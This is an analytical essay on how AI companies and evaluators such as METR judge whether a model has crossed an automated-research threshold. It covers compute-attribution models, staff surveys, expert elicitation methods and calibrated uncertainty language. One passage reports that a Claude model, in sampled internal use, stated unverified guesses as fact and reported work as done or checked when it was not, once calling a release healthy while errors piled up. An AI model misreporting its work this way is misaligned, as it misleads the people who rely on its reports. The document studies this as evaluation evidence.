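If training compute used to contribute 50% to 100% as much to AI progress as software did, software progress has to be 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the overall pace. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the size and cause of the acceleration.

Researchers also need computing power for experiments, so making them faster doesn't speed up software progress by the same factor. If labour and experiments matter equally and only labour increases, progress speeds up by the square root of the increase in labour. Speeding up software progress by 2 to 3 times would then require researchers to work 4 to 9 times as fast. Because improvements also get harder to find, Cotra estimates that they would need to work roughly 10 times as fast, though much higher or lower figures are plausible. Anthropic's staff informally reported a speedup of about 12 times, but such self-reports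 are unreliable.

That is an enormous change. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* says that a fourfold speed-up of this kind would be as useful as giving every technical employee four hours for each hour worked, including time spent in meetings and thinking. At the time, Greenblatt considered it very unlikely that Anthropic's models were providing even a fourfold speed-up. Kwa (2026) started instead from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. In all of Kwa's models, coding agents more than doubled researchers' output, assuming the code was as good and as concise as before. That is compatible with a tenfold gain, but also with a much smaller one.

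### How much of the credit belongs to compute

If Anthropic also gave its researchers far more computing power for experiments, it may have reached the faster pace without speeding them up as much. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration. But this doesn't rule out an increase in the compute used to test research ideas, which is separate from the compute used to train the final model.

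Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model from Greenblatt in which software progress depends on research labour, L, and the compute available for research and development, C:

software progress ∝ L^0.55 × C^0.45

The exponents on labour and compute add up to 1, so doubling both doubles the pace. If AI doubles the effective amount of labour but compute stays the same, the pace rises by a factor of 2^0.55, or about 1.46. Doubling compute alone raises it by a factor of 2^0.45, or about 1.37.

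In this model, a company has a strong reason to increase compute when AI makes its researchers faster. The benefit of a little more compute is proportional to (L/C)^0.55, and the company should keep buying until that benefit no longer justifies the price. If the price of an additional unit stays the same, the company does best by keeping the ratio of labour to compute constant. When AI doubles its labour, it should therefore double its compute as well, so that researchers who produce twice as many ideas can run twice as many experiments.

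The split of credit between AI and compute is then 55 to 45. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's post, gives the result of applying that split to METR's 80%. AI accounts for 44% of the whole acceleration, additional compute for 36%, and other causes for the remaining 20%.

The weak point is the assumption of a constant price. A company that wants more research compute has to buy scarce chips or take capacity from training and paying customers, so each additional unit may cost more than the last. Suppose the cost of an additional unit is multiplied by m each time research compute doubles. The best amount of compute then grows in proportion to L^x, where:

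x = 0.55 / (0.55 + log₂ m)

AI's part of the joint credit is 0.55 / (0.55 + 0.45x). Multiplying by METR's 80% gives its part of the whole acceleration.

| Cost of additional compute, per doubling | Research compute when AI doubles labour | AI's share of the acceleration | Additional compute's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 2.0 times | 44% | 36% |
| 1.15 times | 1.7 times | 50% | 30% |
| 1.5 times | 1.4 times | 57% | 23% |
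| 2.5 times | 1.2 times | 64% | 16% |
| No more compute available at any price | No change | 80% | None |

Tadepalli's claim that AI's share is below half is therefore fragile. In this version of the model, it is false if the cost of additional compute rises by more than about 15% per doubling, which seems quite possible when chips are scarce. The broader claim that compute deserves a substantial part of the credit is more robust, because compute would still get a fifth of the joint credit even if the cost rose 2.5 times with every doubling.

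Other assumptions would make compute's share larger. If labour and compute are less interchangeable than the equation implies, as some interviews in METR's assessment suggest, AI's part of the joint credit stays below 75% even when the cost rises fourfold per doubling. In one interview, a researcher described being limited by "ideas & compute" and no longer by code. The exponents are also uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that companies spend less on research staff than on research compute. If they spend on each in proportion to its contribution, labour's exponent should be below 0.55, which also lowers AI's share.

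Anthropic might also have been slow to move compute to research, but AI would get 80% of the joint credit only if the company had made less than a third of the best adjustment after a year. Tadepalli finds that hard to believe, because such companies are constantly concerned with how to allocate compute.

Figures on Anthropic's research compute would largely settle the matter, but the public figures are too broad. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure, including for serving customers, in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Rapid growth also isn't enough by itself to explain an acceleration. If research compute was already growing fourfold each year during the baseline period, the same growth afterwards could have just kept progress at its old pace as improvements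 became harder to find. Tadepalli's argument therefore requires research compute to have grown faster than before.

### When additional compute is an effect of AI

METR's 80% and Tadepalli's 44% could describe the same events, depending on how each counts the compute that Anthropic bought because AI had made its researchers faster. Tadepalli suggests that METR may have credited the effects of this extra compute to AI, since the compute became useful only once AI was producing more ideas to test.

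Suppose AI doubles a company's labour and the company responds by doubling its research compute, so software progress doubles. If the company then lost AI's help but kept the compute, the pace would fall from 2 to 1.37, and AI would seem responsible for 63% of the gain. If it had gained AI's help but bought no compute, the pace would have risen from 1 to 1.46, and AI would seem responsible for 46%. If it would never have bought the compute without AI, AI would seem responsible for the entire gain. All three answers are valid, and they differ because they compare the same outcome with different baselines.

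Climate scientists have a convention for a similar case. Carbon dioxide warms the air, and warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps more heat. Scientists treat the vapour as a feedback and attribute the extra warming to carbon dioxide, because the vapour wouldn't be there without it. If a volcano had put the vapour into the air, they would count it as a separate cause.

The same rule would work for research compute. Anthropic should count compute it bought to test AI-generated ideas as an effect of AI, and compute it would have bought anyway as a separate cause. The line isn't always clear. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* describes how revenue pays for more compute, with Anthropic's revenue growing about tenfold a year. That revenue comes from selling AI to customers. Compute that Anthropic bought only because this revenue made it affordable would have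 sped up research even if Claude had never helped Anthropic's researchers.

Counting the feedback as an effect of AI makes sense for a threshold meant to warn of AI speeding up its own development, because the additional compute is part of that loop. Cotra's summary of the policy could also support the opposite reading, since it contrasts automation with "acceleration in compute". The choice probably makes little difference to the November determination, because even 44% is enough for AI to be a plausible cause of much of the acceleration. nostalgebraist's explanation casts more doubt on whether the second condition was met, because it would make AI's share small under either convention.

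The separate shares do matter for deciding what to do. Tadepalli argues that the result favours rules that limit research compute. In the model, if AI doubles labour and a rule holds compute constant, progress speeds up by a factor of 1.46 instead of 2. This holds whichever cause the speedup is attributed to.

### The redacted evidence

Outsiders can test Tadepalli's argument because they can see the equation and change the numbers, but they can't test METR's 80% figure this way. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for METR's conclusions about risk. Cotra notes that the redactions include METR's reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster.

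That is a legitimate concern, and METR handled it about as openly as it could. It was free to share its highest-level conclusions, and it published a table listing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know that the public index isn't METR's whole case. Mowshowitz infers that the unpublished case is stronger than the public one.

This may be right, but METR also reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain how to combine it. Publishing everything might not produce agreement, but it would let people with other explanations look for evidence that METR had no reason to seek, as McKitrick and the statisticians who answered him could do with fingerprinting. Critics such as dprkay can currently only redraw one chart.

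Anthropic could probably publish some of the missing information without revealing how it trains its models. It has proposed publishing how it allocates compute. A quarterly index of research compute since early 2024, with the first quarter set to 100, would let anyone check whether compute growth had sped up and estimate how much it contributed to any speedup in progress. Scores for unreleased models, published after a few months' delay, would help show whether a jump or a steeper slope fits the data better.

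Anthropic could make its determination without these answers because the policy also counts expected progress. METR gave the determination some support, finding no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. But the forecast depends on what is causing the acceleration. If AI is doing more and more of the research, the pace should rise well above twice the baseline, but if Anthropic is benefiting from a jump and a moderately steeper slope, the pace should fall to about 1.6 times the baseline.

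New models will provide evidence, though perhaps not quickly. If the pace is 29 points a year, Anthropic's best score would rise by 14.5 points in six months. If the pace is 1.63 times an old pace of 15 points a year, the score would rise by about 12.2 points. The 2.3-point difference is only slightly larger than the gaps dprkay found between what seem to be two versions of the same model.

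## Whether expert judgement can tell that a threshold has been reached

When tests saturate and the trend is too noisy to settle the question, companies ask people who work with the model. Anthropic did this in February 2026 to decide whether Claude Opus 4.6 could "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic", which was then its threshold for automated research. The model had passed most of the tests Anthropic had built to rule this out, so the decision depended mainly on what 16 employees thought.

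### The staff survey for Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic asked these 16 members of its technical staff whether the model could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given better software and tools around it. A yes meant that they put the probability above 50%. Earlier surveys had focused on the heaviest users of Claude, whose work may be unusually easy to automate, so this one also included people who maintain infrastructure.

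Of the 16 respondents, eleven answered that this was unlikely, three that it was likely, and two that the model could already do the job. Some of the five in the last two groups had given other answers that were inconsistent with this, such as very low estimates of how much the model helped them. Anthropic contacted all five and reported that each had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic on reflection. It concluded that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold.

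In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR said the survey provided little evidence about the risk because its lowest answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". An employee who put the chance at 2% had to choose the same answer as one who put it at 45%. If a company ought to declare a crossing when the chance reaches 10%, it can't tell from such answers whether it has reached that point. METR recommended adding an option for a chance below 1%, or letting people write in any percentage.

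METR also objected to the survey's framing. The survey began by telling employees that their answers would help to rule a higher safety level in or out, and it put the main question in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR considered the framing and the small sample minor problems. It took more seriously that Anthropic had counted one employee's missing answer as a no, and it objected to this in May. The employee was one of five whom Anthropic contacted and never directly said that the model fell short, so the accurate result was 15 answers below 50% and one missing.

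METR rated the follow-up conversations as another minor issue. It had seen only summaries of them and had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone. But even friendly conversations bias the count if they correct mistakes in only one direction. If two of the 11 who said "unlikely" had been imagining a harder threshold, such as replacing a senior researcher, their mistakes would have stayed in the count, because Anthropic contacted only the employees whose answers implied a crossing. It could have avoided this by asking everyone to explain their answer.

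METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but it based this conclusion on other evidence. It would probably have disagreed if it had only had the evidence in Anthropic's original report. Mowshowitz complained at the time that the decision relied on "vibes and holistic ad hoc conclusions", but he considered other companies' systems worse.

### From surveys to daily use

In April, Anthropic surveyed 18 people about Claude Mythos Preview. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on its tools. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall if it talked to the respondents, as had happened before, but it didn't talk to them this time.

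Before any follow-up, 31% of respondents had given Opus 4.6 at least roughly even odds. For Mythos Preview, 28% did so, even though it scored well above Anthropic's earlier trend. The Mythos Preview figure is based on 18 answers and has a 95% interval of about 12% to 51%, so the survey could easily have missed a large change in opinion. Employees may also expect more of an "entry-level researcher" as they get used to better models.

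Anthropic said it found that Mythos Preview had not crossed the threshold mainly because its staff had used the model extensively in their daily work, and it did not seem close to replacing researchers, especially senior ones. The Responsible Scaling Officer made this judgement after talking to employees and observing their work. Anthropic conceded that the basis for the judgement was "inherently difficult" to make legible.

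For Claude Mythos 5 in June, Anthropic published more of the basis for its judgement. It had Claude search a sample of 886 everyday uses of a nearly final version for problems, including mistakes that a competent employee wouldn't make. In 41 cases the model had stated an unverified guess as fact, and in 16 it had reported work as done or checked when it hadn't been. In one example, it described a software release as healthy after looking for only one type of error, while 77,000 errors of another type accumulated.

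This is better evidence than a poll, because readers can judge the failures for themselves. Searching for failures is also a reasonable way to show that a model can't replace a researcher, since one serious and persistent weakness may be enough. But people make mistakes too, so the counts would be more informative alongside the rate at which Anthropic's own researchers make the same mistakes.

Anthropic has also used an internal test called CoBench, including on Claude Mythos 5.1. The model receives a snapshot of the company's code, logs and messages from a past date and must find the cause of a problem that engineers later solved. Anthropic thinks that a model able to replace its research staff would score at least 85%, and Mythos 5.1 scored less. The 85% line is also an expert judgement, but critics can dispute a stated number more easily than an officer's overall impression.

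### How well people judge their own speed-up

A threshold based on faster progress is harder to judge, because employees have to estimate how long their work would have taken without AI, which they never observe. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) compared such estimates with measurements. Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 real tasks on software projects they knew well, and the researchers randomly allowed or prohibited AI for each task.

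| Estimate | Change in completion time when developers could use AI |
|---|---|
| Developers' forecast | 24% shorter |
| Economists' forecast | 39% shorter |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 38% shorter |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | 20% shorter |
| Measured result | 19% longer |

The developers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, so the slowdown applies only to the tools of early 2025. Even for those tools, it is uncertain. The 95% interval for the increase in completion time runs from 2% to 39%, and a reanalysis, *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study*, put the probability of a slowdown at only 66% to 79%. The error in self-assessment is better established. If AI had made no difference, the developers would still have overestimated its benefit by 20 percentage points. METR (2025), which ran the trial, also considered "people are bad at estimating speedup from AI"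 a much more robust lesson than "AI slows down developers".

METR (2026) then ran a larger trial, which began in August 2025 and covered more than 800 tasks. Ten developers from the first trial now finished tasks 18% faster with AI, with an interval from 38% faster to 9% slower. The 47 new developers finished tasks 4% faster with AI, with an interval from 15% faster to 9% slower. METR thinks AI probably speeds developers up now, but considers these results very weak evidence of how much.

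The trial became less reliable because developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to do without it. One avoided submitting work that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without. AI helps most on such tasks, so the trial probably understated its benefit. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have deterred some people. Companies are therefore relying more on self-reports while controlled trials are becoming less able to correct those reports.

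Self-reports also depend heavily on the question. In early 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers and distinguished speed from value. A researcher might use AI to build a data dashboard in an hour instead of a week, but if the dashboard hardly matters to the project, the gain in value is small. The median respondent reported working three times as fast, but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how METR worded the question.

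METR's own employees reported the smallest gains in value of any group, possibly because they knew about the earlier trial. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more measures of value. METR could find public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the change.

These findings cast doubt on the best-known figure from inside a company. Anthropic's staff reported in April that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive, an average from a poll of 130 people on the company's Slack. Redwood Research pointed out that it was unclear what "productivity" meant. METR later told Anthropic that it suspected the reports were too high.

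Analysing records of people's work can replace some of this guesswork. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) estimated from work logs that Claude Code made seven METR employees 1.5 to 13 times as fast on the tasks they used it for. The method still relies on an estimate of how long those tasks would have taken a person. METR treats the results as a rough upper limit, because people choose to use AI where it saves the most time.

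People are probably more reliable about what a model did than about what would have happened without it, but even their accounts of what it did need checking. In the first weeks with Mythos Preview, Anthropic heard several claims that the model had independently made a major research contribution. When Anthropic followed up, each contribution was real but smaller or different than people had first thought. In some cases the model had reliably carried out a plan that a person had specified.

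Anthropic checked these claims mainly because they were positive. It also relied on interviews to reach the opposite conclusion, that the improvements behind Mythos Preview came from human research without significant help from AI. The researchers it interviewed had to make the same kind of comparison that misled the developers, and they may also want credit for their own ideas.

### When many judges beat one

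Asking more people helps when each is more likely to be right than wrong and their mistakes are unrelated. If 15 people are each right 60% of the time, the majority will be right about 79% of the time. But if a confusing question makes each person right only 40% of the time, the majority will be right about 21% of the time, which is worse than asking one person.

Averaging numerical estimates helps less when people make the same mistakes, just as related test tasks add less information than independent ones. Let s² be the variance of one person's error, n the number of people and r the correlation between any two people's errors. The variance of their average is:

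s²[r + (1 − r)/n]

As n grows, the second term disappears and the first stays. The group is therefore worth the following number of independent judges, which can never exceed 1/r:

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

| Number of people | r = 0 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 3.1 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| 16 | 16 | 6.4 | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| 130 | 130 | 9.4 | 2.0 | 1.2 |

Nobody has measured r for Anthropic's surveys, but it is probably high, because the respondents work for one employer, see the same impressive demonstrations, read the same benchmark results and use the model through the same tools. If an ability doesn't show up through those tools, they will all miss it. If r were 0.5, Anthropic's 16 respondents would be equivalent to about 1.9 independent judges, and surveying 130 colleagues instead would barely raise that number.

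Adding people from other organisations helps far more than adding people from the same one. Suppose errors have a correlation of 0.5 within an organisation but only 0.1 between organisations. Four people from each of two organisations would be worth about 2.8 independent judges, which is more than 130 people from a single organisation would be worth. METR's recommendation of a larger sample is sensible, since 16 answers can't show much about differences between teams. But a more varied sample would probably improve the estimate more.

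Experts from different professions can make the same errors. In the 2025 trial, developers, economists and machine-learning experts all expected AI to save a lot of time, so averaging their forecasts would also have given a wrong answer. Agreement between groups is informative only if they had different evidence or would have noticed different mistakes.

### Delphi panels

The Delphi method, developed at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s, lets experts learn from each other without letting the most senior person dominate. A coordinator sends each panel member the same question, and they answer privately, giving their reasons. The coordinator then returns an anonymous summary, usually the median, the spread and the main arguments, and everyone reconsiders and answers again. After two or more rounds, when the answers have stopped changing much, the coordinator reports the median and the remaining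 disagreement.

Anthropic's follow-up to the Opus 4.6 survey resembled the second round of a Delphi study, except that it included only the employees whose answers had implied that the threshold was crossed, and they weren't anonymous. In a Delphi study, the 11 who said "unlikely" would have had to consider the reasons of the five who disagreed.

There is reasonable evidence that the Delphi method helps. In a 1999 review, Gene Rowe and George Wright found that Delphi panels beat the simple average of separate answers in 12 studies, lost in two and tied in two. The panels also beat ordinary discussion groups in five studies, lost in one and tied in two. But many of these studies used students and general-knowledge questions, so the results may not apply to specialists judging a new technology.

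Panels also tend to converge whether or not they are right. In one of RAND's first Delphi studies, seven experts estimated how many atomic bombs it would take to cut American arms production by a given amount. Their first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000 and their last from 167 to 360, but nobody could check whether the narrower range was closer to the truth. If panel members move towards the median only because it is the median, their errors become more correlated and their agreement looks more impressive. A company that used Delphi should therefore publish the first-round answers as well as the last.

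### Weighting experts by their record

Roger Cooke's classical model addresses another weakness of surveys, which is that they usually count everyone's opinion equally. It tests each expert with at least ten or so calibration questions, asked alongside the real ones, whose answers the organisers know or will soon learn. For every quantity, the expert gives a low, middle and high value. The truth should fall below the low value 5% of the time, below the middle value half the time, and above the high value 5% of the time.

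The organisers then calculate two scores. The accuracy score is the probability that an expert with perfectly judged ranges would, by chance, do at least as badly as the expert being scored. The information score is higher for narrower ranges, since an estimate that a speed-up lies between 1 and 100 is of little use. An expert's weight is the product of the two scores, or zero if the accuracy score falls below a cutoff.

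For example, suppose two experts each answer ten calibration questions. The truth falls outside the first expert's range twice, once on each side, and the other eight true values split evenly above and below the expert's middle estimates. This gives an accuracy score of about 0.83. The second expert is overconfident, and the truth falls outside the range six times, three on each side, for a score of about 0.002. Even if narrower ranges double the second expert's information score, the first expert gets more than 200 times the second's weight.

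Weighting experts by performance is promising but not guaranteed to beat equal weighting. In 2017, Abigail Colson and Cooke tested the method on 33 professional studies, using most of the calibration questions to calculate the weights and the rest to test them. Performance weighting did better than equal weighting in 26 of the 33 studies. The advantage came from narrower ranges, and performance weighting was somewhat less statistically accurate than equal weighting on the remaining questions. Robert Clemen examined an earlier set of studies in 2008 and found no clear advantage outside the questions used to calculate the weights.

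AI companies could write good calibration questions because they would learn many of the answers within weeks. Before a controlled trial, they could ask staff how much time AI will save. Before testing a new model, they could ask what it will score, or how many of ten particular research tasks it will finish. When a company later asks staff whether research has sped up, it would give less weight to anyone who keeps overestimating time savings.

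It is hard to find questions for testing experts' judgement that are similar enough to the threshold. An employee who predicts benchmark scores well may still be poor at judging whether a model could replace a colleague. Nobody can score that judgement if people never agree on whether the model could.

### What forecasters can contribute

Using outside panels reduces reliance on experts from a single employer. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies prediction, ran a tournament that compared AI specialists with "superforecasters", people with excellent records in forecasting contests. The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the specialists gave it 8.6%. AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

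The institute later asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters when AI would match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. Most experts expected this after 2030. OpenAI's o3 did it in April 2025, within months of the survey.

Forecasters have also overestimated AI's effects. In the Active Site trial, only about a fifth as many novices with AI finished the core tasks as forecasters had expected. The economists and machine-learning experts in the 2025 programming trial were also too optimistic. In these cases, models passed difficult tests sooner than forecasters expected but helped people less with practical work. Four examples don't establish a rule, but a company shouldn't assume that a panel's errors will always be on the safe side.

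Predicting a crossing is also a different task from recognizing one. A forecaster estimates when an event will happen and needs a clear rule for deciding whether it has. An institution that has to recognize a crossing already has the model but often lacks such a rule. A panel might correctly predict that Anthropic will declare in November that a threshold has been met, without knowing whether any model has met it, because the prediction is about the company's behaviour.

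Forecasting can still help if the panel predicts the result of a better test. For a biology threshold, the panel could estimate how many more novices would succeed with the model than without it in a trial of 430 people per group. The institution could compare the panel's probability distribution with its definition of "meaningful" help. Later trials could check the panel's accuracy.

The largest survey of expert opinion on thresholds is *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025), published through Oxford University. In autumn 2024, 166 of the 379 invited experts rated 98 statements about how thresholds should work. The survey didn't test whether they could tell that a threshold had been reached. The experts generally agreed that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds, and that companies might underestimate risks, deliberately or not, to stay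 below them. They disagreed about how to set specific thresholds.

The survey is useful evidence that experts support outside checks. But it included no question about whether any model had crossed a threshold, so it can't show whether the experts would have agreed or been right.

### What ordinary users notice

Millions of users try a model on far more kinds of work than any test covers, and some are more skilled or persistent than the testers. They may find a better way to prompt it, or apply it in a field the company never thought to examine. Users' choices can also be evidence. The developers' refusal to give up AI for $50 an hour suggested more clearly than METR's measured speed-ups that the tools had become valuable to them.

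METR relied partly on this kind of evidence when it accepted that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of automating research. The model had been publicly available for months, and METR knew of no credible report that it had substantially automated any dangerous field of science.

How much such silence should reassure anyone depends on how likely a report would have been. Let p be the probability, before considering the silence, that the model has crossed the threshold. Let q be the chance that a crossing would by now have produced a credible report. After hearing nothing, the probability of a crossing is:

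p(1 − q) / (1 − pq)

If an expert thinks there is a 10% chance that a threshold has been crossed, and an 80% chance that they would have heard about it if it had, hearing nothing lowers the first probability to about 2%. If the chance of hearing about it is only 20%, the probability remains about 8%. For automated research in an open field, the chance of hearing may be fairly high, since researchers like to publish and many people would notice a sudden increase in results. It is much lower for biological weapons or cyberattacks, because a user who succeeds has strong reasons to hide it. A company that has automated its own research may also keep quiet.

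The reports that users do make can also be unreliable. Few users know the exact definition of a threshold, and even Anthropic's staff had trouble answering the question their employer meant to ask. People selling AI products gain from exaggerating what a model can do, and workers who fear for their jobs may play it down. Public models also have safeguards that can hide dangerous abilities from ordinary users. A report that a model "does the work of a biologist" is therefore a reason to investigate, and the investigator needs the work the model produced, the instructions the user gave it, and a fair idea of what the user could have done alone.

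The main limitation of this evidence is that it comes late. Outsiders can't see what a model does while only its developer has it, and a company may use a model internally for months before releasing it, or never release it. METR's argument, which relied on months of public use, was reasonable in April 2026, but Anthropic couldn't have made it in February, when it had to decide whether to release Opus 4.6.

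## How to state confidence that a threshold has been crossed

Experts who judge whether a model has crossed a threshold also have to tell other people how sure they are. METR thought it "unlikely" that Claude Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research. One board member might read that as a 2% chance and another as a 30% chance. If the company's rule is to act at 10%, they would reach opposite decisions. The IPCC deals with this problem through calibrated language, a fixed set of terms for degrees of certainty, each with a stated meaning.

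### The IPCC's two scales

*Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) defines two scales that IPCC authors can use to rate a finding. Likelihood is the probability that something is true or will happen. Confidence describes how well supported the finding is.

| Likelihood term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
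| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The bands overlap, so an event with a 1% chance is both "unlikely" and "very unlikely". Authors should use "about as likely as not" only when they estimate a probability near one half, never to mean that they don't know.

To rate confidence, authors first grade the evidence as limited, medium or robust, considering its type, amount, quality and consistency. They then grade agreement as low, medium or high. They use these two grades to choose one of five confidence levels, from "very low" to "very high". No formula converts the grades into a level, but more evidence and more agreement should each raise the level. When evidence is limited and agreement is low, authors report only those two grades.

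Stating the strength of the evidence separately from the level of agreement would help when reporting AI findings. In Anthropic's staff survey on Claude Opus 4.6, for example, agreement was high by the company's count, but the evidence was limited because all the respondents were colleagues.

Readers can also easily mistake confidence for probability. On the IPCC's scale, "low confidence" means only that the grounds for a finding are weak. But if a company reported "low confidence that the model has crossed the threshold", many readers would conclude that the model probably hadn't crossed it.

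A company deciding whether to declare that an AI threshold has been crossed needs a probability, however poor the evidence. It should give one and rate the evidence beside it. IPCC authors are supposed to give the likelihood of an event only when their confidence is high or very high. That rule would not suit AI thresholds, because the evidence about them is rarely that good. IPCC authors themselves sometimes give a likelihood with less confidence, in findings such as "very unlikely (medium confidence)".

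### How a rating reaches the published summary

Mastrandrea and colleagues suggest that each author write down an estimate before the discussion begins, to keep the group from becoming overconfident. Authors must also provide a "traceable account", a passage in the chapter that explains how they got from the evidence to the rating.

Experts and governments review the drafts. Delegates from the member governments then meet the authors and approve the Summary for Policymakers line by line. The delegates can change the wording, but the summary must stay consistent with the chapters, which they don't negotiate line by line. Governments that have approved every line can't easily disown the summary later.

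Government approval can also weaken a confidence rating. The authors' draft at the 2007 meeting in Brussels expressed "very high confidence" that climate change was already affecting many natural systems. China and Saudi Arabia objected, and the published sentence gave no confidence level.

### From "discernible" to "unequivocal"

The IPCC's best-known finding concerns human influence on the climate.

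| Year | Conclusion | What had strengthened the case |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | The balance of evidence "suggests a discernible human influence on global climate" | The pattern of warming resembled the one expected from greenhouse gases and aerosols together |
| 2001 | Greenhouse gases *likely* caused most of the warming of the previous 50 years | A longer and better-checked temperature record, and new estimates of natural variability |
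| 2007 | Greenhouse gases *very likely* caused most of the warming since the mid-twentieth century | Scientists had also found human influence in the oceans, on individual continents and in extreme temperatures |
| 2013 | Human influence was *extremely likely* (at least 95%) the dominant cause of that warming | Better models, and evidence of human influence on the water cycle, ice and sea level |
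| 2021 | Human influence has *unequivocally* warmed the atmosphere, ocean and land | Years of further warming, and agreement between observations, models and physical theory |

The claim changed between these statements, so they don't show steadily growing confidence in a single claim. The 1995 and 2021 statements are about whether people have warmed the planet at all, while the three in between are about whether people caused most of the warming. The 2021 report called human-caused warming "unequivocal" but still gave a range of 0.8 to 1.3 °C for the amount. If an AI company rewords its threshold between two findings, those findings are just as hard to compare.

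Governments adopted the Kyoto Protocol, which set emission limits for industrialized countries, in 1997, when the IPCC had still found only a "discernible" human influence on climate. Governments can use a rating to judge how strong the case is, and they can decide to act well before it reaches the top of the scale.

### What readers think the words mean

Psychologists have tested whether people understand these terms as the IPCC intends. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, showed 223 volunteers 13 sentences adapted from an IPCC report and asked what probability the authors had in mind. One group saw only the sentences, another could also consult the IPCC's table of definitions, and two more saw a numerical range beside each term.

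| Term | IPCC's meaning | Median answer without numbers in the sentence | Median answer with numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Over 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | Over 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | Under 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | Under 10% | 33% | 17% |

Readers interpreted the terms as closer to the middle of the scale than intended. A quarter of them took "very likely" to mean less than 70%. When the sentence didn't include numbers, the median answer was the same for "unlikely" and "very unlikely". Three of the six sentences with these negative terms contained double negatives, which may have confused people. However, answers didn't differ systematically between sentences that used the same term.

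The table of definitions helped only a little. For the four terms above, the share of readers whose whole range fitted the IPCC's definition rose from 6% to 14%. Putting numbers in the sentence itself worked better. It cut the share of best estimates outside the official range from 53% to 41%.

*Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) describes the same pattern in a much larger survey, with almost 11,000 valid responses in 17 languages. People in every sample read the IPCC's terms as less extreme than intended, and including numbers in the text again helped. According to FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language*, 27% of people interpreted the terms as the IPCC does, rising to 40% when they saw the numbers, so most still misinterpreted them.

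Budescu suggests changing the IPCC's definitions of probability words to fit ordinary usage. Definitions based on how American respondents used the words matched about 40% of British and Australian readers' interpretations, compared with 26% for the IPCC's definitions.

Experts do only slightly better. Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues (2022), in *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports*, asked IPCC authors which probability range best matched each of several ratings. Half of their ranges for "likely" with high confidence fell within the official band, but only 18% did for "likely" with medium confidence. Respondents may have lowered the probability to allow for the weaker evidence, although the official definition of "likely" is the same in both cases. When Janzwood (2020) interviewed IPCC authors for *Confident, likely, or both?*, some treated the confidence and likelihood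 scales as interchangeable, while others saw confidence as a judgement about the quality of the likelihood estimate.

A word for a probability can mislead readers even when they understand roughly what probability it conveys. *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*, by Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues, reports eight experiments with 4,150 people. In one, 481 British residents read a scientist's forecast that called an outcome either "unlikely" or "a small possibility". They took the phrases to mean similar probabilities, 24% and 19% on average, but 48% of those who read "unlikely" thought the scientist was disagreeing with colleagues, compared with 22% of those who read "a small possibility". "Unlikely" also drew attention to reasons why the event wouldn't happen. In another experiment, a numerical range of 10–33% avoided both effects.

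For an AI threshold, "a 10% chance that the model has crossed" is better than "unlikely to have crossed" because it gives the reader a number and keeps attention on the possibility that matters for safety. But the statement will still be unclear if the threshold is vague. Budescu and colleagues point out that people may disagree about a statement that a large and abrupt change in ocean circulation is "very unlikely" because they disagree about what counts as large and abrupt. Similarly, readers may disagree about the probability that a model gives "meaningful" help to novices because they disagree about what counts as meaningful.

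### What a consensus can leave out

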